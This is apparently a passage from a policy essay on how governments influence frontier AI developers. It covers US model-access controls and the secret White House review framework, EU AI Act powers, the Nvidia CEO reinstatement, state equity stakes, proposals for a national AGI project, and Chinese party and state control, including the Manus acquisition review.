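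In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the process in the June order. Trump had disclaimed a mandatory scheme, but Kessler was threatening companies that did not take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had called the order "voluntary in form" in June.

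On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order required. Officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure use it to avoid duplicating each other's scans and to decide which flaws to repair first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Three days later CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations may use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, ChinaTechNews' copy of the story). CNBC's source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

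A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that testing is voluntary and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. The public documents on Gold Eagle support the official. The White House (2026) announced it as a project to find and fix vulnerabilities, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that it does not alter the order's separate process for reviewing models. But that process lets officials help choose the trusted partners, so the White House could have a say over access without Gold Eagle. The approved lists for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 suggest that it already had one in June.

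The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in early August and presented it to the main developers at the White House on 4 August. They agreed to it, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders don't know which models it covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are, and smaller developers are unhappy about that, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Leaked details relayed by Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) suggest that it exempts open-source models and limits how a developer's own staff may use a new model during the 30-day review.

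The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers could learn what the NSA looks for. Neither risk explains why the deadlines and the rules for choosing partners are also secret. A place on the list is worth money, since a bank that gets a model a month before its competitors can repair its systems first. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that nobody outside the administration knew how a company could get a place.

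The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, built without explicit authority from Congress. "Licensing" is slightly too strong, because a developer could still legally release a model without the review, but few companies would take that risk after what Kessler said.

### The EU's power to restrict a model

The European Union wrote its powers over AI models into law, in the AI Act, before using them. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose one if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw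 it from the EU market. The Act's term for these demands is "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission must give the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the measure is adopted. In an urgent case the Commission can act immediately, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. The company can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The measure stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it.

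The Act gives the Commission more discretion than this suggests. The Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before it can require a developer to reduce a risk, but to take the far more drastic step of having a model restricted or withdrawn, it only has to find this "necessary and appropriate". The Commission is also a political body that both investigates and decides, and after only a few months of enforcement there is little practice to judge it by.

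### Safety measure or leverage

Officials rarely admit to using a safety power as leverage, so outsiders have to infer their motives from how they use it. An official with a real safety concern loses little by writing down the criteria, giving reasons, treating similar models alike and allowing an appeal, while one who wants something else from the company has good reason to avoid all four.

| | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | EU AI Act |
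|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | None published | None published | In the Act, but loosely worded |
| Stated reasons | No specifics in the letter | No formal decision to explain | Required for every measure |
| Equal treatment | One company, though it says rival models could do the same | One company | Same duties for all models that pose a systemic risk |
| Appeal | Courts, on narrow grounds | No decision to appeal | EU General Court |

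While the models were offline, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked, among other things, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade the department to restore access. The question about other models matters most, because if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claims, withdrawing Fable 5 did not protect anyone from them.

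Some evidence suggests that officials were genuinely worried. The warning came from Amazon, which had a financial stake in Anthropic's success. The administration also held back OpenAI's model, and it lifted the controls on Fable 5 soon after a technical fix. But the administration reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was also in court against the Pentagon at the time, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, writing that it proved him right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". On balance, the worry was probably real, since officials who only wanted to punish the company would hardly have lifted the controls so quickly.

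But the order fails all or most of the test, whatever its motive. Because the order had no criteria for lifting it, Anthropic couldn't know how much it had to offer and had a strong reason to offer more than the problem required. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, had warned that a government role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports.

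Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point, because attackers adapt quickly, written criteria go out of date, and an official who hears of a serious weakness can't wait for a new rule. But rules can include an exception for urgent cases, like the EU's, which lets officials act first and give reasons soon afterwards. Milder remedies would help too. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for a standard way to evaluate models and for remedies in proportion to the findings. In June, officials could have required a fix within a week and switched off only the relevant features in the meantime.

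### The calls for a blocking power

Anthropic objected to the June order but accepted that the government should have some power over models. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for a government power to block models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In its statement on the evening of the shutdown, the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

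Amodei made a more detailed proposal on 30 November. Government agencies or licensed independent auditors would test frontier models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The government could also halt the development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’: Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for reining in advanced AI* reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

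A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. Developers would need safeguards in place before their systems crossed each threshold. Altman and Brockman also wanted common standards, so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out to faster competitors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

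Critics object that such rules favour incumbents, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. Anthropic, which had raised $81.3 billion in its share offering eleven days before Amodei's essay, could easily pay for auditors that a startup with one promising model might not be able to afford. Common standards would also reduce the competitive disadvantage OpenAI and Anthropic face when they delay their own models, because their competitors would have to slow down too.

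The objection is strongest against rules that apply to every developer and weaker against rules that apply only above a high capability threshold, because a small company would have to comply with those only once it had built a model comparable to the leaders'. The waiting period would burden the leading companies most. But a startup can plan for a threshold only if it knows where it is, so the secrecy of the August framework probably favours incumbents more than Amodei's proposal would.

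A clear statute also has a drawback for developers. In June the government had to rely on a strained reading of export law, which a court might have rejected. If Congress expressly lets the government ban releases, judges will have much less reason to intervene when an administration abuses that power. The independence of the testers would then matter a great deal. A president who can replace the head of the testing agency, or whose officials license the auditors, can influence the findings.

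## State influence over ownership, boards and executives

Governments can also influence who owns and runs a company. In November 2026, President Donald Trump helped Jensen Huang return as chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, days after its board had publicly refused to take him back. Trump had no legal right to choose Nvidia's chief executive, though most other forms of state influence do come with legal rights.

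| Form | What the state can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ties | Nothing formally, though officials can ask | Trump and Huang, 2026 |
| Regulators' conditions | Whatever the company concedes in return for an approval | OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 |
| Golden share | Vetoes over a list of decisions, sometimes a board seat | US Steel, 2025 |
| Equity stake | Votes in proportion to the shares, unless the deal limits them | Intel, 2025 |
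| Merged national project | What the leading researchers work on and who may use the results | Proposals since 2024 |
| Nationalisation | Everything, including who is in charge | Atomic energy, 1946 |

The table is ordered roughly from weakest to strongest influence, but the terms of a deal can matter more than its type. For example, the US government's one-tenth stake in Intel gives it fewer rights than its single share in US Steel.

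### How Huang lost his job and got it back

Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told employees on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife. One affair was with Alice Huang (no relation), an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company. US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence, and the Justice Department was investigating possible export-control violations at the company, which denies wrongdoing. The Chinese government denies that she was a spy, and nobody has publicly proved either allegation. Nvidia's board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*, which cites Nvidia's filings.

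WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* describes the campaign that followed. A petition to reinstate Huang began on 13 November, and many current and former employees signed it. Trump said on 16 November that he "would certainly not mind" Huang's return. The next day Huang posted that he would be "honored" to come back if the board thought it best for the company. Later that day the board's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO".

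Trump and Vice President JD Vance lobbied for a reversal over the following weekend. Vance consulted Attorney General Todd Blanche and then told directors that the government did not consider Huang a security risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The New Republic's *Trump Sent Vance to Save Jensen Huang’s Butt*. On Sunday 22 November, Trump posted that rehiring Huang would be best for the company and the country. The directors voted unanimously to reinstate him the same day, and Nvidia announced the decision on Monday.

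It is still unclear who spoke to Nvidia's directors. Semafor reported that Trump dialled into a board meeting. TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return* quotes him as telling CNBC, "I spoke to them, let me put it that way." But The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board* reports that he would not say whether he had called into the meeting, only that he "was represented at the board".

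Accounts of Vance's part also differ. After Huang's closed interview with House investigators on 1 December, Representative Ro Khanna said Huang had told them that Vance telephoned the board to urge Huang's return (Lotz, 2026, *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*). Huang gave a milder account at a public Senate hearing two days later, testifying that Vance had called him and offered the board access to officials who could give assurances, according to IBTimes UK's *'Vance Called Me'*.

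### The board's reasons and the president's claim

Jones said the board believed Huang was "the right person to lead NVIDIA" and that his return served stockholders, employees, partners and customers. The company added that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that he posed no national security risk. Trump said "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do," according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

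The directors may have believed that the founder was the best person for the job and still needed pressure to rehire him. The board already knew about the petition when it refused on 17 November, so the petition alone can't explain the reversal. Over the next five days, the stock market had one of its worst weeks since 2008, Trump and Vance lobbied the board, and officials gave it assurances.

The share price is a plausible alternative to Trump's explanation for Huang's reinstatement. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% on the day of the announcement, and the directors had good reason to expect a large gain. When CNBC asked Trump whether the falling share price had influenced him, he answered "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term", according to Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved'*. IBTimes UK's *Trump and JD Vance Lobbied NVIDIA to Reinstate Jensen Huang* reports another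 motive from Politico's sources, who said that Trump and Vance valued Huang as an advocate of open-source AI. If so, they wanted him in the job partly for his views on AI policy.

The assurances are probably the best evidence that the government made a difference, because the board cited them and could have got them only from the government. But they were weaker than they sounded. Blanche said the government "does not possess evidence that he has engaged in any unlawful conduct", which is different from finding that a foreign intelligence service had not compromised him. Ten days before the vote, Blanche had said that the FBI was investigating and that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about Alice Huang. Trump limited his assurance to "everything we know".

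Huang told House investigators that the government had never given him a counterintelligence debriefing about the relationship, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He also said he believed he had once fallen asleep in a room with her and his devices, in Shanghai in 2024. Nvidia named neither the officials nor their evidence, though the officials may have had good intelligence that they couldn't share. The administration that vouched for Huang was also campaigning for him. The board took him back before finishing its investigation into whether a foreign service had targeted him.

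The administration has a reasonable defence. The government has a real security interest in the company that makes most of the world's AI chips, and it knows more than any board about foreign spies. If directors ask whether an executive is a risk, officials should answer. Trump also stated his preference publicly, whereas most presidents who lobby a company would do so privately. The board also kept its precautions. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Jones stayed on as chairman, the investigation continued, and a new committee of independent directors oversees export controls and national security.

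### Persuasion, pressure or capture

Nobody has produced evidence that Trump or Vance threatened Nvidia. They may not have needed to, because the government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China and was investigating one of its customers. Trump overrode the board's refusal to bring back the chief executive if the directors gave in because they feared for Nvidia's export licences, but he only persuaded them if the assurances and the share price changed their minds. The board's minutes would help to show which happened. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that some senators want to subpoena the directors.

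A court is unlikely to settle the question, because Trump issued no order that anyone could challenge and shareholders who made 31% in a day have little reason to sue the directors.

The intervention may also affect Nvidia's later decisions, since Huang now owes his job partly to the president. The two men were already close, and Huang told House investigators, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). According to Hindustan Times' *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers*, Huang said the administration had solicited Nvidia's $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom. A month after the donation, the administration let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Huang testified that the donation and the approval were unrelated. If they were related, this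 would look more like the capture Stigler described, in which a company gets what it wants from the state.

This case is limited evidence about AI laboratories, because Nvidia mainly supplies them. It publishes some open models, but it does not decide what Claude or ChatGPT will refuse to do, and nothing suggests that Huang's return changed any other company's usage policy or release plans. The case still shows that a president with no shares and no legal power over a board can help reverse the board's most important decision in less than a week.

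Huang's case doesn't show that the president could remove a laboratory chief executive he dislikes, because Huang was a popular founder whose staff and investors wanted him back. If a president tried to oust Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the company's staff and investors would probably oppose it. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of that company's directors. These arrangements protect directors from investors more than from officials, who can pressure a trustee as easily as a director.

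### Generals and reservists

Companies also hire former officials for their experience and contacts. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, stepped down as head of the NSA and US Cyber Command in February 2024. In June he joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which can block a model's release. OpenAI said he would help it protect its systems against increasingly capable attackers. Few people know more about how a foreign government might steal model weights, and most developers would need such advice to defend themselves. Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance secrets in 2013, called the appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights.

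There is no public evidence that Nakasone has taken instructions from his former colleagues. A retired officer doesn't have to obey the Pentagon, and one director cannot decide a vote alone. The more realistic worry is that a former intelligence chief will naturally find the agencies' requests reasonable, and that other directors will defer to him because he can discuss secrets they can't.

Executives who also serve as military officers have a more direct conflict of interest. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. The Army wanted their advice on using new technology, and part-time service is an old way to get civilian expertise. But executives who advise a military customer as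 its officers owe loyalty to both the buyer and the seller. Keeping them out of contract decisions would deal with the obvious conflict, but they could still learn what each side wants.

### Conditions for OpenAI and for Nvidia's exports

Regulators gain influence over a company's ownership when the company needs their consent to change it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its plan to turn its business into a more conventional company in practice needed the approval of two state attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based, are responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, then dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

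The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring proceed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee stayed under the Foundation and can require safeguards, including halting a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but is not a board member.

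The attorneys general used their power over charities to strengthen the people inside OpenAI who oversee it, and they published the terms, which don't let either state decide what the company builds. This makes it one of the easier cases of state influence to defend. The terms still depend on how independent the Foundation is, and its board has mostly the same members as the company's. If the Foundation's directors never disagree with the company's, the attorneys general will have little to enforce.

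The Commerce Department's deal on Nvidia's exports is much harder to defend. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China in return for export licences. Trump said he had asked for 20%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Export controls exist to keep dangerous technology from adversaries, and giving the government a share of the revenue does not make a chip less dangerous. The administration answered that the H20, Nvidia's chip in the deal, was an older design, so the country might as well profit from it, but the chip's age would be a reason to lift the control rather than to charge for a licence.

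When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, he raised the government's share of the sales revenue to 25%. The deal gave officials a reason to want Nvidia's Chinese sales to grow, though it gave them no vote at the company.

### Golden shares and the stake in Intel

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government took a golden share, a device that Chinese state bodies also use in internet companies. The share lets the president appoint one director and veto specific decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad, closing plants or cutting the promised investment. In September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened a veto.

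A golden share in a frontier developer could let a government veto the release of new models, the sale of the company or the storage of model weights abroad. A written agreement would define the veto, so the company would know in advance which decisions the government could block. But the share can last indefinitely, and the government need not explain a veto, whereas a regulator usually must explain an order.

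On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chip maker Intel, resign at once over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House four days later. On 22 August Intel announced that the US government would take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Nearly all of that was money the government had already awarded Intel under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and a related defence programme but had not yet paid. Tan remained chief executive. Trump told reporters that Tan had come in "wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

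The government's stake in Intel gives it very little formal control. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at a fixed price only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. But Intel warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, where it earns most of its revenue. The government argues that taxpayers who rescue a company should share in the gains, as they did after the 2008 bank rescues.

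A stake like this in a frontier developer would also worry safety advocates because it would give the government a financial interest in avoiding launch delays. If CAISI, the government's testing centre, found a dangerous flaw in a new model a week before launch, a delay would reduce the value of the government's own shares. Officials might still order one, but they would face a conflict of interest that a regulator with no shares doesn't have.

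### Proposals for a national project

The best-known argument for going further is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. He thinks "no startup can handle superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any person), because private laboratories are too easy for Chinese spies to steal from and nobody would let a company's chief executive control a technology that could decide a war. He trusts the military chain of command and the constitutional limits on it more than a corporate board.

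Aschenbrenner imagined the companies working with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and did not expect the government to seize them. The core research team of a few hundred people would move to a secure site. Companies could still sell civilian products, but the government would decide what the core team worked on, who held the model weights and when to slow down for safety. Each company would nominally join by agreement, but it would have little real choice if refusing meant losing its best researchers and its access to computing power.

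In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would see such a project as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. There is a separate dispute about whether one project would be more dangerous than several competing ones.

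Convergence Analysis, a research group, thought open nationalisation was unlikely and unnecessary. Its *Soft Nationalization* (2024) predicts that as AI becomes more important to national security, the US government will add controls one at a time, through security rules, contracts, export controls and oversight of management. So far this has been the better forecast. By the end of 2026 the government had helped choose the first customers for two companies' models and had the newest systems on its classified networks, without buying either company. A gradual approach lets officials correct mistakes, but it also means Congress may never vote on how much control the government should have in total.

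Talk of nationalisation grew in early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In March, Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology companies that they would bring nationalisation on themselves if they both took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it might be better if AGI were a government project, although he did not expect it to become one. Both men's companies sell to the Pentagon, and neither man was proposing a law.

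Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long opposed government control of AI development. He and other market advocates argue that competition produced the American lead and that a state monopoly would lose it through politics and caution. They also fear the power a government would gain over its citizens if it alone controlled the most capable systems. Supporters of a national project can reply that only about half a dozen companies compete at the frontier anyway, but that still gives users other products to switch to, and gives engineers who want to quit and say why other places to work.

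### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States has created a state monopoly over a new technology before, in atomic energy. After the atomic bombings of Japan, Congress considered a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in controlling it. Scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against the bill. Congress instead passed one that created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and the commission took over from the Army the following January.

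Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and nearly all the plants that could make it. Private citizens could own neither the material nor the plants. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon. All information about making weapons or fissionable material was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a scientist with no government connection. Anyone who passed it on in order to harm the country could face the death penalty. Five commissioners, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed, ran the system, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw them. Companies and universities still did much of the work as contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

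Under civilian control, the president could still overrule the experts. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed. Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later. He had every right to do so as the elected president, and the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb. But in 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which officials used his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him. In a state monopoly, an expert who loses his clearance has no other employer in his field. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

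The US government's nuclear monopoly also slowed civilian use. In 1954, Congress let companies build and run reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and separated the two jobs. A national AI project that both built and tested its models would have the same conflict of interest.

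The nuclear precedent fits AI badly in important respects. In 1946 the US government already owned the nuclear industry, because the Army had built it with public money, and was the only customer for its main product. A government that nationalised AI would have to compensate private shareholders and would take over products that hundreds of millions of people use. It would also have more difficulty controlling access to the technology. Congress could ban private ownership of plutonium because almost nobody had any, but anyone with an internet connection can already download the weights of a capable open model.

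## Party and state control of AI developers in China

China has not nationalised its leading AI developers. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba belong mainly to private investors, and their own managers run them. But the Communist Party and the government can influence each company in several ways at once. A company is unlikely to stop them in court, because Chinese judges also answer to the party.

### Party committees and golden shares

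The party's constitution requires a party organisation in any company that employs at least three party members, and the Company Law requires the company to support the organisation's activities. The party committee decides major questions in a state-owned company, while in a private one it carries out party policy and checks that the company obeys the law, but has no statutory right to overrule the chief executive. A committee in a private company still gives officials a way to make their wishes known without issuing an order, particularly if senior executives belong to it. Outsiders rarely learn what these committees discuss, so it is hard to tell how much they have affected any decision about an AI model.

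Golden shares are easier to trace because they appear in company registration records. In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund set up by the national internet regulator, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of the three seats on its board. A similar state company took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023. A single director can be outvoted, but can still see the company's plans early and object to them. Both subsidiaries deal in news or video, and the state seems to have wanted influence over what they publish. There is no public evidence that a golden-share director has decided how a company trains its AI models.

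### Registration of public models

Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Registration is officially called "filing" but works like a licence. In 2024 an unnamed employee of an AI company told the *Financial Times* that the company failed on its first attempt, had to guess why, and took months to pass. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of that year.

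A technical standard of February 2024 sets out what developers must test. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, and most of the rest concern matters like discrimination, privacy and trade secrets. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The standard gives the state a say in refusals for every public chatbot in the country, whereas the Pentagon asked one supplier for fewer refusals. The standard doesn't cover models kept for research or sold only to businesses or agencies that do not offer them to the public.

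### The duty to assist intelligence work

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. US officials often cite it as proof that Chinese companies must hand over whatever the security services want. Chinese officials reply that Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations.

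No AI developer is publicly known to have received a demand under Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, so the law is evidence only of what the state may ask for. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law, argued during the dispute over the telecoms company Huawei that the exact wording matters little, because a company could hardly refuse the security services whatever the statute provided. The law has no procedure comparable to the one that let Yahoo take its objections to a secret US court in 2007.

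### Money and chips

The state has become more important as an investor because foreign investors have pulled back. According to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026) cites a count by PitchBook, a data company, that state-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. It also cites a report that strategic AI companies have needed official approval to accept American money since April 2026.

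State investors don't necessarily gain control, however. In June 2026, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first round with outside investors. Many people expected the state's semiconductor fund to lead the round. Instead, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself, according to a source cited in Jiang's (2026) *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the round was more than twice as large and included powerful state-backed institutions. In both accounts, the state now has some stake in DeepSeek's success, but Liang apparently still runs the company.

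Officials also influence which chips developers use. Local governments subsidise computing power for startups. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that DeepSeek ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is right, getting a capable model mattered more to the officials than having DeepSeek follow their advice.

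### The halted listing of Ant Group

Ant Group, a payments and lending company that has since begun to train AI models, was due to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a world record. On 24 October its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, told an audience that included senior financial officials that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Regulators summoned Ma and two of Ant's executives on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, citing that meeting and changes in the regulatory environment.

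The regulators had a serious case for stopping the listing. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only around 2% of its lending on its own books, so banks would bear nearly all the losses if borrowers defaulted. Draft rules published on the day of the meeting would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of each joint loan. But regulators had known about Ant's business for years and had approved the listing only weeks earlier. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed officials, that President Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the listing. The published documents do not mention Ma's speech.

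Ant apologised to investors and did not contest the decision. In April 2021 it agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou later took 10% of Ant's consumer finance business. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his voting rights fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Six months later, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan, nearly $1 billion, and said most of the problems were fixed.

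Halting Ant's listing was an override. The restructuring was closer to capture, although much of it was supervision that any country might impose on a large lender. Concern about bad loans does not obviously explain why Ma had to give up control, but Ant presented the change as better corporate governance, and no published order required it.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human help), had moved out of China before the state intervened. Its founders set up the original company in Beijing in 2022. Manus announced in July 2025 that it had moved to Singapore, and in December Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying the company (Fortune, 2026). Press reports put the price at $2 billion or somewhat more.

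In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus. In March the authorities called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then stopped them from leaving the country, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters and relayed by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that its security-review office had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The announcement gave no reasons and did not name Meta (BNN Bloomberg, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

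Meta, an American company, was buying Manus, a Singaporean one, so China's authority over the deal isn't obvious. A Chinese disputes lawyer writing for Chambers, a legal publisher, reconstructs the reasoning. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment made in China "directly or indirectly", and Manus began as the work of engineers in Beijing. On this view, Meta was indirectly buying a Chinese project, wherever its owners had registered it. But nobody can tell in advance how much connection to China is enough for the law to apply. The same law makes a security-review decision final, so the parties could not ask for reconsideration or sue. Anthropic, by contrast, got a hearing and a published opinion when it lost in Washington.

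The state's case is that a company shouldn't be able to build a product with Chinese engineers and infrastructure, then relocate and sell it to a foreign rival. The United States made a similar claim when it forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business. China's commerce ministry said it supports international business that follows Chinese law, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the prohibition is probably the first of its kind in Chinese AI to become public since the current review rules took effect in 2021.

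Meta gave way, and it had business reasons to do so, since advertisers based in China paid it more than $18 billion in 2024. In June, earlier investors in Manus, including Tencent, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again, with its founders in charge.

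On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that travel limits on both founders had ended and that Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore. The company's overseas headquarters remains in Singapore, but Chinese investors now hold most of the capital and it is hiring in Beijing.

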